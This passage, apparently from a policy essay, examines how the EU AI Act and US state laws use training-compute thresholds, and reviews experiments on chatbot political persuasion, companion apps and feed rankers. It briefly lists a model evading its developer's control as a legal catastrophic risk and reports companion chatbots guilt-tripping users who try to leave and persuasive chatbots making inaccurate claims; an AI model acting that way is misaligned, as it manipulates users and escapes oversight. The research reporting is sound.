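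The company behind the companion chatbot needs this information. A platform that trains and runs its own feed ranker doesn't need it, and neither does a city that buys a fraud score, because the city gets a finished program and builds nothing on top of the model. If a rule should be judged only against its own objective, as Schuett proposes, then leaving out the ranker and the score is not an error.

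Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, argue that the original proposal for the Act grew out of debates about narrow systems such as COMPAS, a US program that predicted whether defendants would reoffend and consisted mainly of a statistical regression. Rules based on intended purpose suited software like that, but not general models. On this account, the definition of generality was meant to cover what those rules couldn't, and nobody expected it to identify influential narrow systems.

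The supply-chain argument does not fit the definition perfectly. A transcription model might be used in court software, hospital dictation and phones, and the developers of these products would all depend on a model they did not make. The Commission still excludes such a model from the definition. This is defensible, since a buyer can test a single task much more easily than an open-ended range of tasks.

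The duties on systemic risk also depend on the definition, which is a bigger difficulty. Article 3(65) describes those risks partly in terms of public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The needs of downstream developers don't explain why a risk to society should count only when it comes from a general model. That restriction needs a separate justification, such as evidence that the most capable models create dangers that narrow ones do not.

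## Compute thresholds and frontier status

The AI Act limits its "systemic risk" category to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, and it identifies most of those models by how much computation was used to train them. Three US states also use training computation to define frontier developers. Who has the heaviest duties therefore depends on how developers count that computation and what they may leave out.

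### Counting the operations

The six in the Commission's approximation for training compute, 6 × parameters × tokens, comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a total, which makes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 8 billion parameters that processes 15 trillion tokens therefore needs about

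6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP

This is about seven times the Commission's 10^23 criterion for general-purpose models, but only a fourteenth of the EU threshold for systemic risk and less than a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

Developers can also start from the hardware. The European Commission gives the formula

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L is how long they run in seconds, H is their peak speed and U is the share of that speed they actually reach. One example in its annex uses a chip with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, running at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. If renting a chip cost $2 an hour (an assumed price), the bill would be about $11 million. Estimates may be off by up to 30 per cent.

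The Commission chose compute because it roughly indicates general capability and because developers can estimate it easily and early, since a large training run takes months of planning and a reserved block of chips. Neither reason concerns how a model affects its users.

For the systemic-risk threshold, developers have to count all compute that adds to the model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data, even data they later throw away. They can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model in distillation, where a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. A small model can therefore gain some of a large model's abilities while its official compute stays low.

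### The current thresholds

| Law | Trigger | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, top tier | General-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP (a presumption), or designation by the Commission; no revenue test | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 2 August 2025, with fines from 2 August 2026; models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
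| California, SB 53 | Foundation model above 10^26 operations; extra duties if the developer's annual revenue exceeds $500 million | All frontier developers: publish a transparency report for each new model and report critical incidents within 15 days. Large ones: also publish a safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents; large developers also file a disclosure statement | 1 January 2027 |
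| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers | 1 January 2027 for the disclosure statement; 1 January 2028 for the framework and audits |

The maximum fine in the EU is 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). New York's penalties apply only to large developers and are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

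The 10^26 figure is older than the state laws. President Biden used it in an October 2023 executive order that required developers to report very large training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and California later wrote the figure into SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment repealed the original article and replaced it with definitions that match California's almost word for word.

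Exceeding the compute threshold does not by itself make a model a frontier model under these laws. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires the model to be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for "generality of output", and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* set the same three conditions. A feed ranker trained with ten times the threshold compute would therefore presumably fall outside all three laws.

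The revenue test only narrows the group further. It counts the gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates in the previous calendar year. A start-up that trains a model above 10^26 operations but has little revenue has only the lighter duties. A platform company with $100 billion in revenue but no frontier model has none of these duties, however many people read its feed.

The state laws also define the danger narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three kinds of things:

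- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This list does not include persuading a million people not to vote, even if the most capable model in the world does it. The closest item is theft by false pretence, which could cover a model that runs scams on its own if a single incident did enough damage. The state laws' duties to assess catastrophic risk therefore leave out most social influence, both because they apply only to frontier models and because they name only certain harms.

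California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on the first two criteria and reasonably well on the third. Because the review is meant to keep the law focused on frontier foundation models, it is unlikely to extend the law to narrow systems.

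### Rebuttal, designation and the role of reach

In the EU, crossing 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before training begins. It can then argue that its model is an exception, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The provider can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not that safeguards make it harmless. Because the Commission doesn't treat "most advanced" as a fixed level, a model just above 10^25 FLOP may have a better case for exemption each year.

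Under Article 51, the Commission can also place a model that falls below the compute threshold in the top tier if the model has "capabilities or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The provider's duties start when it learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking the Commission to reconsider.

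Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists seven criteria for these decisions:

1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data;
3. the training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time or energy;
4. the kinds of input and output;
5. benchmark results and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do, how well it adapts to new ones, how autonomous it is and which tools it can use;
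6. its impact on the EU's internal market due to its reach;
7. the number of registered end-users.

The last two of the seven criteria concern reach. The Commission must presume that a model has a high impact on the market if its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This presumption settles only one criterion, so reaching that number doesn't automatically place a model in the top tier. There is no equivalent threshold for consumers, so a companion chatbot with five million private users and no business customers would create no presumption, although the Commission could still consider those users when assessing the model behind it.

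It is also unclear whether a model could be designated for its reach alone. Article 51 mentions "impact" as an alternative to capabilities, which suggests that a popular model with unremarkable capabilities could qualify. But the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the provider of such a popular model could argue that it poses no systemic risk in the legal sense, however many people use it. Designation would be hardest to challenge legally for a model that is both widely used and close to the frontier.

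The Commission can look beyond compute and count users, but only for models that are already general-purpose. These criteria do not cover the reach of a feed ranker or a fraud score. The first objection to the argument about thresholds, which relies on the Commission's power to use these criteria, is therefore correct for general models but irrelevant to most narrow ones.

### Harmful manipulation

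One duty in the EU's top tier does concern persuasion. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, names four systemic risks that providers in this tier should always assess. Three resemble the concerns in the state laws: loss of control, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The fourth is harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

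The Code is a voluntary way to meet a binding duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. Providers that don't follow it have to show the Commission how else they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the Code. Providers of less advanced general-purpose models can choose to adopt the Code's commitments on systemic risk.

The duty to assess manipulation therefore depends on the capabilities of the underlying model, with its actual use playing only a small part. Three of the earlier test cases show how this works:

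- The provider of the frontier model with a few expert users has to assess whether it could manipulate large populations.
- If the companion chatbot runs on a model in the top tier, that model's provider has the duty, but the company that designed the companion's personality and decides how it keeps users talking does not.
- If a campaign tunes an 8-billion-parameter model on political messages, probably nobody has the duty.

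One reason for this arrangement is that the provider of a top-tier model can test it once for thousands of products. Another is that the most capable models may be the most persuasive. But much of what makes a chatbot manipulative may come from its product design, such as how it responds when a user tries to leave, and the model's provider may never see that design. The Code also requires providers to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but only for top-tier models. It places no duty on an agency that stops benefit payments using a small model.

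### When a modified model gets a new provider

A campaign that tunes an existing model might become the provider of a new one. The European Commission accepts this in principle when a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. In practice, its indicative criterion is again based on compute, and is met when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

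For the 8-billion-parameter model, the mark is

(7.2 × 10^23) ÷ 3 = 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Suppose a campaign fine-tunes the whole model on 50 million tokens of political messages, or about 500,000 messages if each has 100 tokens. This takes about

6 × (8 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.4 × 10^18 FLOP

The campaign has used one hundred-thousandth of the compute needed to reach the threshold. Because the number of parameters is the same in both calculations, the new training reaches the threshold if it uses a third as many tokens as the original training. Here that would be 5 trillion tokens, or 50 billion such messages, which is more than any campaign has.

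If the campaign doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold as the cutoff. For a model outside the top tier, the cutoff is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The campaign's tuning would still be about 14,000 times too small to reach it.

The Commission uses a relative threshold because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. A fixed threshold would therefore treat the same modification differently depending on the size of the model. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold, and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. It wants to avoid classifying every small firm that adapts an open model as a provider, and most of those firms are presumably doing something harmless.

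The amount of data in a modification is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changes. A few thousand well-chosen examples can change a model's tone, political slant and willingness to flatter. Experiments on tuned chatbots, discussed later, test how much such tuning adds to persuasion. Since the one-third mark is only indicative, the Commission could in principle decide that a smaller modification had changed the model's capabilities significantly, but it gives no example of this.

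Even then, the campaign wouldn't have to assess manipulation. As the provider of a modified general-purpose model outside the top tier, it would have to document its changes, describe the data it added and have a copyright policy for those data. It would have to assess systemic risk only if the original model was in the top tier or the Commission designated the new one as top-tier.

The Commission says that the original provider of a top-tier model can't reasonably foresee how modifications above the one-third mark will change the systemic risk. This implies that smaller modifications, including those made by a campaign, are at least partly the provider's concern. Two campaigns could use the same messages and reach the same voters, yet a company would have a duty to consider manipulation only for the one that tuned a top-tier model.

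### How closely compute tracks capability and risk

Critics objected to compute thresholds before most of these rules applied. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. In her view, legislators who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

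Hooker compares Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, with Llama 3 8B, a much smaller 2024 model that outperformed it. Falcon's developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Llama 3 8B has the same size and reported amount of training data as the model in the worked example, which gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of Falcon's compute. A threshold set between the two figures would have covered only the weaker model.

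Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that this compares models from different years. Companies with the most chips can also use better data and training methods, so the largest training runs at any given time are still likely to produce some of the most capable models. If the aim is to find the frontier, the comparison is a reason to update the threshold regularly, which Article 51 requires the Commission to do when necessary. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which partly addresses the problem of capable models that needed unusually little compute.

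I think this reply works for dangers that appear first at the frontier, but it does not work as well for persuasion.

If writing an effective political message takes a fixed level of ability, cheaper models will reach that level a year or two after frontier models do. A threshold that rises with the frontier will by then be further above those cheaper models.

Using more compute while a model is running can also improve its results. A user can have the model reason at length, give it tools, or ask for 100 drafts and keep the best. In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the techniques they surveyed for improving a finished model raised benchmark scores more than using five times the training compute would. The EU threshold counts only the compute that developers use to improve a model before release, so it excludes the compute used when people run the model. It does include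 the compute used for reinforcement learning, which teaches many current models to reason, because that is part of training.

Cost partly limits the gap, because someone has to pay for the extra compute with every answer. Cost matters less for a campaign using a small model, which can produce 100 drafts of a short message cheaply. Annex XIII also lets the Commission consider a model's autonomy and tools, but only case by case.

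A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26 (90 per cent intervals). They also considered a relative threshold that would include models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date. Their median forecast was that it would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. However, a developer couldn't be sure whether its model was covered without knowing how much compute its competitors had used.

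These criticisms are mostly about how well compute measures capability. Better measurement would help catch a small model that is unexpectedly good at persuasion, but not the benefit-fraud score, which is influential because the agency acts on it. Using compute only as a first filter would also miss the score, unless another test covers the systems the filter removes.

### Proposals to change the EU figure

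The Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the AI Act. In July 2025, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted to raise the threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned about the technology's dangers, also supported a revision.

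The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This matters for social influence because the Act mentions reach in those criteria, while the threshold concerns only compute.

Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold. He added that observers expected tens of models to cross it in the following months. Raising it would exempt the less advanced of these models from the top-tier duties, including the duty to assess manipulation. If the Commission adopted the 10^26 figure from the state laws, the 8-billion-parameter model's training compute would be less than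 a hundredth of the EU threshold, instead of a fourteenth.

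## The influence of small and specialised chatbots on users

The main objection to the second premise, that social influence does not depend closely on breadth or compute, is that persuasiveness may rise steeply with compute. If it does, compute thresholds would cover the most persuasive chatbots anyway. Raising the EU's threshold would also matter little for persuasion if the models below it could hardly persuade anyone. Researchers have tested this objection in large experiments with chatbots that argue about politics, but they know much less about companion chatbots, whose influence comes more from attachment than from argument.

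### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the statement again. The effect is the difference in average opinion between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Across 707 issues, it averaged 9.4 points on the scale, which is a measure of how far opinion moved, not of the percentage of people who changed sides.

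The researchers varied the models' size, instructions and post-training (the training after the main run that shapes how a model responds) to estimate what each contributed.

| Change | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the training compute, all models | 1.59 |
| Ten times the compute, models with identical chat tuning | 1.83 |
| Ten times the compute, models with their developers' own tuning | 0.32 (not statistically reliable) |
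| Newer post-training of GPT-4o, same estimated compute | 3.50 |
| A second model picks the most persuasive reply, open-source models | 2.32 |
| The same method, developers' finished models | 0.63 |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations, open-source models | 0.26 (not statistically reliable) |
| Instruction to give facts and evidence, against a plain instruction to persuade | 2.29 |
| Personal information about the user | 0.43 |

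The objection is partly right, because larger models do persuade more. With identical tuning, the fitted line predicts a persuasion gap of about 6.8 points between the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, and the largest Llama model, which took about 5,000 times as much compute. A regulator who knew nothing else about two models that far apart in compute should expect the larger one to be more persuasive.

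The gap is much smaller near the legal thresholds. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Using the estimate for all models, a model exactly on the EU's line for systemic risk would be more persuasive by

1.59 × log10(10^25 ÷ (7.5 × 10^23)) ≈ 1.8 points

GPT-4o gained almost twice as much when OpenAI changed its post-training.

Among the most advanced models, those trained with more compute were not more persuasive. By outside estimates, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 each took more than 10^26 FLOP to train, enough to cross the compute threshold in the US state laws. They moved opinion by 10.51 and 9.05 points. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, at an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was below the threshold and moved opinion by 11.76 points. Developers tune their models in different and mostly secret ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. But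 regulators have to deal with models as companies tune and release them.

Personalisation had little effect. The researchers gave some models the participant's initial opinion and reasons, and in some conditions also demographic details, but no method of using this information added more than one point. A campaign with detailed voter data would therefore have gained less from using that data than from adding one sentence telling the model to use evidence.

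### A small model with help from a large one

In *Study reveals 'levers' driving the political persuasiveness of AI chatbots*, an announcement of the results for the journal's publisher, Beckwith reported that even small, open-source chatbots can be effective political persuaders. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with only general tuning for conversation, moved opinion by about 6 points. When a second model chose among its draft replies, the effect rose to about 9 points, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model above the EU threshold.

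This result is weaker evidence for the second premise than it looks, because the second model was a version of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues had trained it on tens of thousands of conversations to predict which replies would change people's opinions. A frontier model therefore judged the small model's drafts at every turn, and both models contributed to the 9 points. A smaller judge might do just as well, but this experiment can't show that someone with a laptop and no access to a large model would get the same result.

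A small campaign could more easily train its model to imitate conversations that had worked before. In the experiment, this added 0.26 points, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. The campaign in the earlier example, which tunes a model of this size, would probably gain little from the tuning itself. It would still have the 6 points that the model achieves with general tuning, and perhaps 2 more from better instructions.

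General tuning also takes few resources. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models*, tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples from a public dataset unrelated to persuasion. Its messages were as persuasive as those from Meta's own tuned version of the same model, which had gone through extensive private training.

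### Persuasion and accuracy

Models in the *Levers* experiments persuaded mostly by supplying many factual claims. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44 per cent of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions. Storytelling was less persuasive than facts. Telling models to make moral appeals, or to listen at length before arguing, worked less well than simply telling them to persuade.

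Another AI model checked more than 466,000 of the claims and rated 81 per cent as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. The conditions that increased persuasion tended to reduce accuracy. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, tuning and instructions, the effect reached 15.9 points, and almost 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

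False claims don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. David Rand, who co-authored the study, explained in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that needs many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

Among models with identical tuning, the larger ones were more accurate, so a small chatbot that shifts opinion as much as a large one may leave its users worse informed. But frontier models are not always more accurate. In one of the experiments, more than 30 per cent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

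### Single messages and elections

Campaigns also send one-way messages such as emails, posts and leaflets, and model size matters even less for these. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 25,982 American adults that tested messages of 150 to 250 words, written by 24 models on ten US policy issues. A message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Messages from GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most advanced models, were not significantly more persuasive than those from Qwen1.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters.

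In the main analysis, doubling a model's size added about 0.9 points, but a curve that flattens sooner fitted the data better. On that curve, going from 300 billion parameters to 3 trillion would add less than one point. The likely reason is that larger models more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued for the right side, and the best models already did this perfectly. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, so it is less certain than the flattening itself.

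In the *Levers* conversations, each tenfold increase in compute raised persuasiveness by roughly the same amount, without the flattening seen in short messages. A short message needs only a few good points, while a conversation may give a model more chances to use its knowledge. Compute is therefore a somewhat better guide to a model's persuasiveness in conversation than in short messages.

Researchers disagree about how much conversation adds to persuasion. In the *Levers* experiments, conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message, by 41 per cent for GPT-4o and 52 per cent for GPT-4.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither interactive nor tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The *Levers* estimates come from a much larger study and probably deserve more weight.

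All of this concerns opinions on policies, and people may hold their views of candidates more firmly. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. According to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the study, the 2,306 US participants rated their support for Donald Trump and Kamala Harris and then talked with a chatbot that favoured one of them. Participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them.

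Science News reports that after conversations of around six minutes, Harris voters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved almost 4 points towards him on a 100-point scale, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris. A month later the effects were weaker but still present, and few people had changed how they planned to vote. In Canada and Poland, opponents of a candidate moved about 10 points. This difference between countries is several times the effect that the *Levers* study predicts from ten times the compute, although the two studies used different questions. Persuasion may depend more on how settled voters' opinions are than on which model a campaign uses.

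### Fading effects and paid attention

Newer experiments have found larger effects than most people would have expected a few years ago. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several groups of human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared in advance and could win cash prizes. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. In a separate test, they were more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

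Speed and length seem to explain most of the advantage. The models wrote almost 300 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When limited to short replies at human speed, the models did no better than debaters who had since received eight hours of coaching. A small model can write just as fast, though it probably has fewer facts to offer. The study did not include one.

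The effects also fade. In the *Levers* study, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after 5 to 10 months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The increase in donations had also disappeared about four and a half months later, when the researchers gave people another chance to donate. A campaign that talks to voters in the last week before an election would lose much less of its effect by election day than one that starts a year earlier.

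People may also say they agree with a cause but do nothing about it. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, recruited 14,779 adults in the UK and asked them after a conversation to sign a real petition with their name and email address. The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the models and strategies that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The fact-heavy strategy changed opinions most but was the least effective of eight at getting people to sign. The signatures that the conversations produced came mostly from people who already supported the petition, while the changes in opinion were among people who didn't yet support it.

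The evidence that larger models persuade more and the evidence that tuning matters more than size both come from measuring opinions, so neither result necessarily applies to actions such as signing, donating or voting.

Opponents can weaken a chatbot's influence by accusing it of bias. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with a chatbot that corrected a mistaken belief about economic policy. A short warning that the model was biased against the participant's party reduced the correction's effect by 28 per cent, though most of the effect remained.

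Getting people's attention is a harder problem for campaigns. The researchers in the UK experiments paid people to take part, whereas a voter at home can ignore a chatbot that offers a 15-minute conversation about housing policy. Participants in the *Levers* study could leave after two exchanges without losing their fee, yet they stayed for seven on average, so people don't necessarily find these conversations tedious once they have started. But these participants were paid to start, and none of the experiments tested a campaign that had to win voters' attention first.

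The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* supports the earlier point that reach can outweigh the effect on each person. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the most persuasive messages are rarely even ten times as persuasive as average ones. The *Levers* figures also support this, since a campaign whose chatbot moves opinion by 9 points could match one whose chatbot moves it by 11.76 points by holding about 31 per cent more conversations.

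Fading and inattention are good reasons to doubt that the effects would be as large in an election. They are weaker reasons to doubt the comparisons between models, because they presumably reduce the influence of large and small models alike. This would not hold if larger models were much better at getting people to start a conversation or come back for another, which these experiments didn't measure.

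### Companion chatbots

Companion chatbots have little trouble getting people's attention, because their users return by choice. They can have social influence without changing anyone's politics. They may affect how long people stay online, how lonely they feel and how much time they spend with other people.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined how companion apps respond when someone says goodbye. The researchers had a GPT model play a human user who exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz, and two people sorted the manipulative replies into six types. In one type, the chatbot implies that the user is hurting it by leaving. In another, it presses the user to answer a question, and in a third, it carries on as though the user had not said goodbye.

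Because software played the user, these 1,200 conversations show how the apps behave but not how people react. They also don't show why the apps behave this way. A company might have told its chatbot to keep people talking or tuned it on long conversations, or the model might be imitating clingy characters in its training data. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation requires intent, so it would cover the first case but perhaps not the last, although a user who feels guilty about closing the app has the same experience whatever the cause.

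Companion chatbots can also help people. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes an experiment in which people talked with a chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session than before it, and on most days less lonely than a control group. However, loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, probably because of the repeated measurements, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the chatbot. The analysis included only people who completed all seven days, so it would leave out anyone who found the chatbot useless and gave up.

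A week is too short to show whether people become dependent. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) surveyed existing users of companion chatbots and found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. It did find an indirect link, as heavier use was associated with problematic use, which was associated with loneliness. Problematic use was highest in two groups, labelled "Lonely Moderate Users" and "Fulfilled Dependent Users". Heavier users also had smaller social networks, but they may have turned to chatbots because they already had few friends.

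Only a randomised trial can separate these explanations, and OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the questions the researchers registered in advance. They compared a chatbot with an engaging voice, one with a neutral voice and one that used only text, and also compared personal conversations with impersonal and open-ended ones. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, emotional dependence and problematic use. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), on the same trial, argues that heavy use alone can't explain such outcomes, because the user's behaviour and the chatbot's affect each other. It cites earlier research on the companion app Replika, which found that dependent users often believed the chatbot had needs and emotions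 they had to look after.

A company can design a companion chatbot to speak in a warmer voice or ask about the user's day without spending more on training. It is therefore plausible that training compute is a poor guide to how attached users become to a companion. This still needs testing, because these studies examine products and users and don't compare large models with small ones. A more capable model might remember more and hold better conversations, and so attract deeper attachment.

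### How well compute predicts a chatbot's influence

The evidence on political chatbots supports the second premise in a limited form. Across the full range of models, those trained with more compute tend to be more persuasive, but the relationship is too weak for a threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP to separate persuasive chatbots from harmless ones. Post-training and instructions can affect persuasiveness as much as a tenfold difference in compute. A model is also most persuasive when someone has set it up to persuade, and a company can do this with a model above or below the threshold.

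The number of people a chatbot reaches complicates this conclusion. Hundreds of millions of people talk with general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, according to Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders. The companies that train the largest models run most of the popular chatbots. The chatbots with the greatest total influence on opinion are therefore probably built on models above the EU threshold, whose providers already have to assess the risk of manipulation.

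The thresholds can miss both a companion app with millions of devoted users and a modest model, and a political campaign's chatbot built on a small open model. The campaign's chatbot could probably persuade people who talked with it, but the campaign would first have to find them. Political campaigns send billions of text messages each election cycle, so they can start such conversations, but they can't make anyone reply. The operator of a social media feed doesn't have this problem, because its users have already opened the app.

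## Feed-ranking systems on large platforms

A feed ranker writes nothing and argues for nothing, so any influence it has comes from deciding which of other people's messages get attention.

### How a ranker orders a feed

A ranker gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score, and sorts the posts by score. X, formerly Twitter, released the code for its "For You" feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets*. According to the company's description of the code, xAI's *X algorithm*, candidates come from accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform. A neural network estimates the probability of each kind of engagement with each post.

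Platforms differ in what they predict. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying, watching an embedded video and lingering on a post for at least two minutes, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, describe. TikTok reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video. The score is a weighted sum:

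score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + …

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight the company gives to that reaction. Twitter published some of its weights in 2023. By the account in CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, a like counted for half a repost and a reply for 27 reposts.

Suppose the ranker has three candidate posts for one user. The probabilities here are invented, but the weights in the first score are Twitter's.

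| Post | Like | Repost | Reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| News report | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Insult aimed at the other party | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.66 | 0.10 |

With Twitter's weights, the insult ranks first because it is the post most likely to provoke a reply. It ranks last if a reply counts for no more than a repost, and first at any reply weight above 3.

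The predictions are the same in both cases. An engineer can change the weight without retraining the model, so millions of people may see a different feed even though the model's training compute hasn't changed. Platforms change these weights often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*. Twitter had already updated its published weights once by the time the institute analysed them.

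X's current ranker also shows that a model can be narrow even when its code comes from a general-purpose one. X's engineers adapted the code from xAI's open release of Grok-1, a large language model. But the ranker only predicts whether a user will like, repost or reply to a post, so it is no more general-purpose than any other feed ranker.

### What ranking by engagement promotes

People don't always want to see more of what they react to. Milli and colleagues tested this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts the ranker would have shown each person and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed, then mixed them and asked the person about each one.

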